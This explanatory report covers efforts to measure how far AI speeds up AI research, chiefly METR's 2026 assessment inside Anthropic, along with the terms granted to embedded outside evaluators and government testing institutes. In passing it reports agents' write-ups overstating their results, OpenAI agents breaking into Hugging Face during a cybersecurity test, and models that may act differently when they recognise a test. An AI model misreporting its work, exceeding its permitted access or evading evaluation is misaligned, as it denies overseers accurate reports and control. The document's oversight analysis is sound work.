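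This is compatible with OpenAI's 46%. OpenAI's researchers break a project into pieces, give agents the pieces that seem suitable, and decide what to do with the results, while Epoch's models had to find a good idea themselves. OpenAI's own data suggest the same weakness. Using Epoch AI's classification of research tasks, OpenAI found that its agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but that high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output.

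*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked for six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of research.

These tests cover very few problems and may understate what AI contributes inside a company, where people can correct an agent before it wastes days on a bad idea. They also go out of date quickly. Epoch tried two newer models that had already been exposed to the human method, and they did better without fully solving the task. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from recalling that method rather than inventing one. A fair test needs a good method that people have discovered but no model has been exposed to, so Epoch can't repeat the same test every few months. Companies have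 a steady supply of such unpublished methods.

Epoch also found that the models' write-ups overstated their results. This matters for companies that rely on AI to help measure AI research. OpenAI tries to judge agents by how a task turned out, but a classifier that gave weight to an agent's own account would tend to score the agent too highly.

### What the companies' figures are worth

Critics have good reasons to discount these figures. A company may want to impress investors with its progress while reassuring regulators, and it can change or drop a measure. OpenAI changed its method between two reports that came out ten weeks apart. A wrong figure may do more harm than no figure if governments base policy on it.

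Even so, some of the figures are more credible because publishing them was inconvenient or put the company at a disadvantage. OpenAI let competitors see its loss curve, and it reported that more than half of its agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. Google's finding of no significant speed-up is harder to classify. It doesn't help Google's reputation for rapid progress, but it may reassure people who worry about losing control of AI.

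A company's figures can also reveal a trend even if their level is hard to interpret. At the prices customers pay, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents was worth more than $600 in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* uses these data to estimate a growth rate that no public record would have shown. Some of the growth may come from switching to more expensive models, so the amount of work probably grew more slowly than its dollar value.

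OpenAI's figures on its own safety restrictions may be the most useful for policy. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its model Astra after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, it cut the computation allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models by 59.2%. But the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. A rule that slows work on one dangerous model may therefore mostly shift research to others. This evidence is thin because it covers only one week at one company, but nobody outside OpenAI could have provided it.

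Companies' figures on their own progress would be easier to trust if they used fixed definitions. Researchers have proposed fourteen measures for companies to report. OpenAI says companies should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. In November it promised to keep watching for signs of such self-improvement, but gave no date for its next report.

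## METR's assessment inside Anthropic, August to October 2026

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined internal records at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research and development. Outsiders normally know such records only through a few published figures. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny, and published its assessment on 5 November. METR took no payment and used the free tokens it received mostly to analyse data.

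METR saw benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, pretraining and reinforcement learning metrics, headcounts, and data on training compute and employees' use of AI. It also saw forecasts for a future model and staff surveys, and held about fifteen interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it had expected.

METR could not search Anthropic's systems freely. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and Walker (2026), writing for Radar Digital, reports that it declined some. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

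METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so all the scores for those models came from Anthropic. In a separate evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, METR (2026) could run the model for ten business days with its reasoning visible, but it relied mainly on Anthropic's information, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests itself. In the longer assessment, METR could ask researchers what the numbers meant, but an error in how Anthropic had tested a model would have been hard to find from records alone.

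### How much faster the models improved

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The finding covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) simplified the finding, reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

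The published evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR got different results depending on how it analysed the scores.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with earlier |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the scale | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
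| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2 times |

To estimate a change of pace, researchers plot each model's score against its date. The simplest method is to fit one line to the models before a chosen date and another to the models after it, then divide the second slope by the first. Suppose a company's best model scored 128 in March 2024, 147 in October 2025 and 170 in October 2026. The best score rose 19 points in 19 months, or 12 a year, and then 23 points in one year. The ratio is 23 / 12, or about 1.9, so the last year brought almost two years of progress at the old pace.

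The score at the bend strongly affects the ratio because it ends one line and starts the other. If the October 2025 model should have scored 150, the earlier pace would have been 13.9 points a year and the later one 20, a ratio of only 1.4. A real analysis includes more models, so each score matters less. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 allows for errors in individual scores but not for the choice of which models to include.

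That choice affects the estimate considerably, which falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes every developer's models. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

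The range from 1.1 to 2.9 arises because the distance on the scale between an easy task and a hard one depends on an assumption about how difficulty is distributed. Test results show only which tasks a model can do. Suppose a company's models master one more level of tasks in one year and two more in the next. If all three steps are the same size, the pace of progress has doubled. If the two later steps are each half the size of the first, the pace has not changed, and if they are each one and a half times its size, the pace has tripled.

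According to Brinsa, METR found that most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The scores therefore cannot rule out a very small acceleration. More data from the same tests may not help much, because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

### Models that only Anthropic's staff had used

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the newer internal models rule out a single jump at Mythos with no other change in the rate of progress. He accepts that the public models alone are compatible with that explanation, so outsiders who rely on them could reach a different conclusion about 2026. Adding the internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Claude Haiku system card (a company's document about a model and its tests), to about 1.9.

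A one-time jump and a lasting acceleration can look identical at first. Suppose models had been gaining one point a month, and six months after the last measurement a new model is 12 points higher instead of 6. There could have been a one-time jump of 6 points, or the pace could have doubled. After another six months, the best model should be 18 points above the starting level if there was only a jump, and 24 if the pace had doubled. Telling the two apart requires measuring a later model, which the company may have months before the public does, or may never release.

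For models that had no release date, METR used the day each became available to most Anthropic employees. This date is also more relevant for studying research acceleration, since a model can start helping researchers as soon as they can use it.

An analysis has to apply such dates consistently. Suppose employees always get a model three months before the public, and two successive models reach them a year apart. If an analyst dates the older model by its release and the newer one by its first internal use, the gap shrinks to nine months and progress appears a third faster than it was. Dating both models by first internal use avoids this error, as well as the distortion when a company changes how long it waits before release.

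METR's access solved the problem of missing models and dates, but the result still depends on tests that only Anthropic has run. METR did not run the internal models that strengthen the case for acceleration, and nobody outside the company can check their scores.

### How METR arrived at 80%

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Possible causes include hiring, better training methods and help from AI. In one interview that Brinsa describes, a researcher said that staff had often skipped experiments that needed a day or two of coding, and that with AI they now tested many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

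METR judged that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when progress began to accelerate. By October 2026, it thought AI accounted for most of the acceleration, "perhaps" 80%. METR calls this subjective estimate substantially uncertain. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for the estimate. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted text.

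METR mostly described people getting more done with AI. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a speedup from AI alone of about 1.7 times if the pace of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the change. This matches a calculation on a logarithmic scale, where 2^0.8 is about 1.74. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be 1.2 if the total acceleration is 1.3, and 2.4 if it is 3. If AI caused only half of a twofold acceleration, its contribution would be 1.4.

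Lifland and colleagues treat the 1.7 figure as a sign that events are five months ahead of *AI 2027*, their scenario of very rapid AI development. They now expect that in 2027 an AI company would rather keep its automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers. METR's guess about the cause therefore had a large effect on these forecasts, although it is one of the findings readers are least able to check.

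### The staff's estimate of twelve times

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure for their own work. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, they said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster on average in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Researchers could work 12 times faster and still improve models only twice as fast, because their labour is one of several inputs. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for chips, and ten quick experiments can all fail. Cotra tries to estimate how much more labour it would take to double the rate of progress.

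The first step is to separate better algorithms from more computation. Let c be the part of annual progress that comes from growth in training compute and a the part that comes from algorithms, both measured on a logarithmic scale. If total progress doubles while computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor k, where

2 × (c + a) = c + k × a, so k = 2 + c / a.

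If computation grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, as in the earlier estimates from Epoch AI and Ho and colleagues, c / a is 0.84 and k is about 2.8. Cotra's own range for k is 2.5 to 3. She widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Finding better algorithms requires both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so research output grows with the square root of their product. Making research two to three times as fast without extra compute then takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and later ideas take more work.

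Cotra finds it striking that this is close to the employees' 12, but the agreement depends heavily on assuming that labour and experiments matter equally. The same speed-up would need only 2.8 to 5.2 times the labour if research output grew with labour to the power of two-thirds, and 8 to 27 times if the power were one-third. Almost any staff answer between 3 and 27 would therefore fit some plausible version of the model.

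There are also reasons to think the employees overestimated the gain. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, had already doubted a figure of four times in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It took the figure to mean that AI was worth as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, in meetings and thinking as well as coding, and thought so large a gain very unlikely. People who vote with emoji may be thinking only of the tasks they now give to AI.

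### Two versions of Anthropic's risk report

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements from August with what the company had written privately. Anthropic's risk reports set out how dangerous the company thinks its models are. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praised the August edition for voluntarily disclosing a lot of new information.

In the public version, Anthropic reported that its research was going considerably faster than it would without AI, though less than twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were saturating.

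In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures for one leading indicator. It thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing the result as about two rather than below two.

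The public statement was literally consistent with Anthropic's central estimate of 1.97, but that is 1.5% below 2, and nobody can measure research acceleration nearly that precisely. A reader of the public version would probably have imagined a figure noticeably below 2, and would not have known that Anthropic thought it might already have passed 2.

A factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects two things:

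- Capabilities are improving twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in computation or other inputs.

In a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra interprets METR's findings as showing that it already has. Whether it has depends partly on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. A faster baseline period would give a lower ratio.

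METR assessed the August document in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible, since an early warning is only useful if it comes before the risk is high. Anthropic also deserves some credit for showing METR both versions, which allowed METR to make the comparison.

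### What Anthropic removed

METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The material Anthropic removed included important intermediate measures of training, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. According to Walker, it also included detailed estimates of AI's own contribution to model development. METR says it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect.

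These redactions affect some findings much more than others. Readers can see the AECI estimate, its interval and the alternative results, and can argue about which analysis is best. They can't do this for the 80% figure or for METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Lorica (2026) considers the bottleneck finding significant in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

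Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its full case is stronger than the part it was allowed to publish. That may be true of what caused the acceleration, but the hidden evidence seems to have settled less about how large the acceleration was. METR's published benchmark analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9, and after seeing everything, METR would still not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. The two ranges measure different things, but the second is hardly narrower. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure about it.

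Outside criticism would help most where the evidence is ambiguous, because another researcher might notice an explanation that METR had missed or weigh the same facts differently. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, and readers can't know whether this made its criticism milder.

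Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, agreed with much of what METR had concluded. In a post that AP reported and Brinsa quotes, he wrote that AI was accelerating Anthropic's research but that the exact amount was "hard to say". He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and that competitors could learn from it how to go faster.

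This argument is stronger for a detailed account of a bottleneck than for an overall estimate of how much AI contributes. A competitor could use such an account to decide where to put its engineers and chips. An overall estimate would reveal less about Anthropic's methods, though it might encourage competitors to spend more on AI agents. Readers cannot judge whether Anthropic's choice of what to redact was sensible, because they don't know what each redaction contains.

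The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. He wants Congress to see the full assessment and everything else Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, know about the subject. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the assessment.

A subpoena could give elected officials the evidence without giving it to competitors, if Congress kept it confidential. The public would still have to trust someone else's reading of the evidence, but would no longer depend on METR's alone. Companies might let evaluators see less if they expected Congress to demand the results. Congress could reduce that risk by demanding the same information from every frontier AI company, including those that had not let evaluators in.

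### Reasons to doubt the result

Anthropic may simply have been catching up, as nostalgebraist suggests, by repeating an advance that OpenAI had made in 2024. This fits with METR itself listing an unusually slow historical rate as a reason the true acceleration could be lower than its estimate. The estimate of 1.4 for all developers also gives this view some support. If that figure is right and AI caused 80% of the change, AI has made progress only about 1.3 times as fast. This would be at the top of the range that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, 1.15 to 1.3.

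However, catching up would not explain everything. An estimate of 1.4 is still an acceleration, and Claude Fable 5.2 later scored about five months above the trend on Epoch's index, which Anthropic does not control. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial speed-up. This makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it, although it does not correct any errors in the data that Anthropic gave them.

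A second doubt is whether the jump in capability at Mythos Preview came from a larger model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, suggested that Anthropic might have used more computation than its usual trend would predict, and leaked information had described a new tier of models larger than Opus. If size explained the jump, progress could slow again once growth in computation did. METR's evidence counts against this explanation, because METR examined the computation data directly and newer internal models continued to improve quickly. But Anthropic has not published the data others would need to confirm this.

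The same analysis raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises its models for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate AECI scores compared with Epoch's. METR suggests instead that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. An outside body could test this by running the internal models on questions Anthropic had never seen, but METR's assessment did not include such a test.

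Even if the pace of progress has doubled, AI may not be the cause. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that this would not be entirely reassuring. It describes a loop in which more capable AI provides more research labour, which increases total research effort, which in turn produces more capable AI. If AI has not added much labour, the speed-up must have another cause. One possibility is that each unit of research effort now yields more, for example because of advances in reinforcement learning. Research effort would then improve AI more than people had thought, and AI could speed up progress more once it does contribute a lot of labour.

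Davidson is less sure that the acceleration will keep growing. He thinks a twofold speed-up from extra labour rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments already prevents AI from accelerating research much. But the shortage could still limit research later, when researchers have many more ideas than they can test. Some better algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, which need more chips however much labour AI supplies.

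## The terms on which outside evaluators are let in

METR could study Anthropic's internal records because Anthropic invited it. Most people who test AI models have no invitation, so they open an ordinary account and accept the same terms of service as any other customer.

### Testing with an ordinary account

Those terms often forbid what a tester needs to do. They typically bar customers from trying to get around a model's safeguards, but a researcher has to try this to find out whether the safeguards work. The researcher's prompts look to an automatic filter like those of someone who wants to misuse the model, so the company may suspend the account. It could in principle also sue.

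In March 2024, Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other researchers asked AI companies for a "safe harbour", a promise to protect people who test models in good faith. Under the legal part, a company would not sue researchers who followed set rules, such as reporting flaws responsibly. The technical part would protect their accounts, either by letting a university or other independent body vouch for researchers in advance or by offering an independent appeal against suspensions. More than a hundred researchers signed a letter of support.

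Companies adopted only some of this. Several had already promised not to sue people who looked for conventional security flaws, and OpenAI extended its promise to research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research. Anthropic and Meta kept sole discretion over who counted as acting in good faith, which leaves researchers exposed when they and the company disagree. A promise not to sue also does little for a researcher who loses an account halfway through a long series of tests.

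Testing is also expensive, and even METR relies partly on tokens that companies supply. An outsider who used agents as heavily as the median OpenAI researcher did in October 2026, at $2,400 a day, would spend $72,000 over six weeks (30 working days).

An ordinary customer also sees only what goes into a model and what comes out. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models covertly work against their developers, helped write *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which argues that auditors need more access than this. Inputs and outputs are enough for capability indicators such as the ECI, but auditors can learn little from them about why a model behaves as it does or how its developer uses it.

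### From testing before release to working inside

Until 2026, outside evaluators who got more than a customer's access mostly received a finished model shortly before its launch. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence to safety claims. The company could also control what the evaluator published. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it the model's full written reasoning, but METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.

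METR had already done a broader assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR could say that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic removed far more from the autumn assessment. This suggests that redaction depends heavily on the question being studied, since an account of what makes research faster is worth more to a competitor than most safety findings.

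In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before release, and the risk depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

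The heads of several companies endorsed embedded evaluators in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed Anthropic on 12 September with a promise of "employee-like access". Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for outside organisations to work inside companies.

OpenAI then published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle is that a company should have time to fix problems before the assessor publishes them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a measurement of how fast research is going, because the company has nothing to fix.

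On 29 September, AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the companies may have to choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

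### What the agreements allow

METR was already inside Anthropic when the company leaders made their pledges. OpenAI announced its first agreements, with four organisations, on 16 November. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. METR's question at Anthropic was how much AI speeds up the company's research, and none of the four OpenAI projects is about that.

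The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are best known, those with Apollo Research and with Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave. The Apollo entries draw on its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and on terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The third column draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

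| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How much AI speeds up research | Whether models subvert their developers, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
| Length | 11 weeks | 4 months | 6 weeks |
| Access | Internal records and about 15 interviews, but no unreleased models | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests and records |
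| Payment | None, but free tokens | By general policy, a market rate that never depends on the result | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| What the company may ask to remove | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limits on publishing | None disclosed | Restrictions on using what employees say | No results about internal-only models |
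| What the evaluator may disclose about the limits | That Anthropic made redactions | How redactions affect the conclusions | Whether redactions affected the conclusions, and which requests OpenAI refused |

*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (Apollo Research, 2025) sets out Apollo's policy on payment and bars any staff member with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company.

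Outside evaluators cannot freely choose what to investigate. METR's first project at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and METR sets its own priorities only within that run. Transluce can ask for more access during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Anthropic dropped one of the checks METR had planned.

The fourth organisation, Goodfire, is a company that studies the inner workings of models. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that Goodfire turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, which is some evidence that it values its independence.

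These terms are better than the ones METR accepted in June. The evaluator no longer needs OpenAI's approval for the whole text, and Apollo's agreement rules out redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable, though such a finding can still be kept secret for other reasons.

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive an unredacted version of Transluce's findings. If Transluce discovers that an unreleased model deceives its testers far more often than any released one, it can tell the committee but not the public. This restriction would be even more damaging to a study of research acceleration, since the strongest evidence at Anthropic came from models that only its staff had used.

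If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo in conversation that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also lets the company block a true statement about something that left no trace in the records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

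### The promise of employee-like access

Critics compared these terms with what Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with that employee. Von Arx thinks these conversations matter because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

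OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said that OpenAI was giving evaluators deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. But he considers Altman's promise of 12 September, which OpenAI did not mention, much stronger.

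Some of the doubt about OpenAI's intentions dates from October, when NPR reported that the company had fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they feared that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of employee-like access. After the November announcement, Korbak called that promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

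Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, they could make other employees more cautious about what they tell evaluators, who need people inside the company to explain records and point out what is missing. The approved list could make this worse, because OpenAI knows which employees the evaluators are likely to have spoken to.

More criticism came within three weeks. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users. Apollo may have meant limits in the original agreement rather than a new restriction. Either way, if Apollo finds no subversion, readers will need to know how much it was able to search.

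### Five minimum conditions

On 18 September, two months before OpenAI's agreements, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. They asked for five things:

- Evaluators should be independent of the company and control their own reports. They should have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
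- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, and to speak directly to the company's board. Redactions should be temporary and protect only critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- Companies should not be able to punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether by suing them or by causing them to lose their funding.
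- Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

No agreement clearly meets all five. Transluce comes close on independence, because it takes no payment and has editorial control, although OpenAI had to approve the staff it sent. Apollo's policy of charging a market rate is compatible with the letter as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Goodfire fits least well, since it works mainly for the company it is assessing.

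OpenAI has a better variety of outside evaluators than Anthropic, with four organisations compared with one in the autumn assessment, but each of the four examines a different question. If two of them studied the same evidence, readers could see whether they reached the same conclusion, which would be especially valuable where the public cannot see the evidence.

The letter would let a company hide a trade secret for a limited time, but the redaction rights at both companies are broader. Nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so a right to remove "non-public information" can cover almost any evidence. Transluce's list of terms includes no time limit, but its direct line to the board committee meets another part of the same condition. Transluce will document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard published by the Forum, so that readers can compare them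 with those of other evaluations.

Evaluators have weak protection from retaliation. Transluce's terms include a way to escalate disputes, but no promise about lawsuits or future funding. A company can also retaliate against a critical evaluator by not inviting it back, a risk that METR acknowledged after its work at Anthropic.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives outside evaluators enough access. OpenAI's evaluators may see more of its models than METR saw of Anthropic's, but they face tighter limits on talking to staff.

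One weakness of the letter is that some signatories would benefit from its demands. They include the chief executive of Transluce, a member of METR's policy staff and the heads of other evaluation companies, all signing in a personal capacity. But many academics who do not run evaluation organisations also signed, and most of the conditions resemble what people expect of auditors in other industries.

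Even full access would not guarantee a useful result. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure that outside evaluators produce something useful. In METR's work at Anthropic, for example, much of the internal evidence was ambiguous even to those who saw it.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators in companies may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if the companies ignore their findings. It proposes that a company state specific safety claims and that the evaluator try to verify or refute them. Results would then be easier to interpret, because everyone would know beforehand what the evaluator was testing. Claims about research acceleration could be tested the same way. For example, a company could claim that its models are improving less than twice as fast as in a named period,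 and publish the formula for calculating this before the evaluator sees the data. Because a company might choose claims that are easy to defend, the evaluator would also need some say in the wording.

### Too few, too close and too alike

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too closely tied to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, which took part in the investigation, says Christiano joined the board only after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR.

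Critics have also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long regarded advanced AI as a possible cause of catastrophe. METR says it takes no funding from frontier AI companies. Defenders of the evaluators say that AI research has always been a small field, and that former employees of AI companies are well qualified to judge what models can do.

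This defence explains why the ties exist but does not remove the risk of bias. People who share a movement's assumptions may look hardest for the dangers they already expect, and could find it hard to criticise friends. A prior belief that AI is dangerous would tend to push an evaluator towards a higher estimate of research acceleration, while loyalty to a company might push it towards an estimate more favourable to that company. Readers cannot assume that these biases cancel out.

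The shortage of qualified evaluators makes these conflicts harder to avoid. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its project at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. Repeating that twice a year at six companies would take about 330 person-weeks, or six to seven people working all year, for a single indicator. METR may be able to manage this, but doing so would leave it with fewer people for other work and give one organisation great influence over what the public believes.

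Other candidates have different drawbacks. Booz Allen, a large defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients and is not known for being close to the AI safety movement, but its commercial work could create other conflicts of interest. Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. Competitors have the expertise and motivation to find faults, but they also have a reason to exaggerate them, and no company would want to show a rival its training methods.

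Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI and signed the Forum's letter, told Curi that the companies' voluntary steps were good but depended only on their goodwill. Congress is considering a bill that would instead put government evaluators inside AI companies.

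## Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests AI models, but neither can force a company to give it access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began work in November 2023. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers can change its task without a new law. AISI had more than 30 researchers by May 2024, and in December 2025 the UK government (2025) described its testing team as the largest of any government-backed AI body. AISI also funds outside work, and by February 2026 it and its partners had raised £27 million for a grant programme on AI alignment.

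The American institute, CAISI, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. CAISI is the government's main contact for companies that want to collaborate on testing. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate the leading Chinese models and publish the results. A later president could withdraw that instruction.

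Companies take part by choice. AISI describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". It also signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. If one of these companies withdrew, AISI could still test its released models as a customer but would lose early access. The EU's AI Office has legal powers to demand access.

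Both institutes' roles shifted in the autumn of 2026. On 22 September, the British Prime Minister promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI securely. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) gives the institute a key part in this work but states that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". AISI will therefore help write good practice with companies whose models it tests and whose goodwill it needs.

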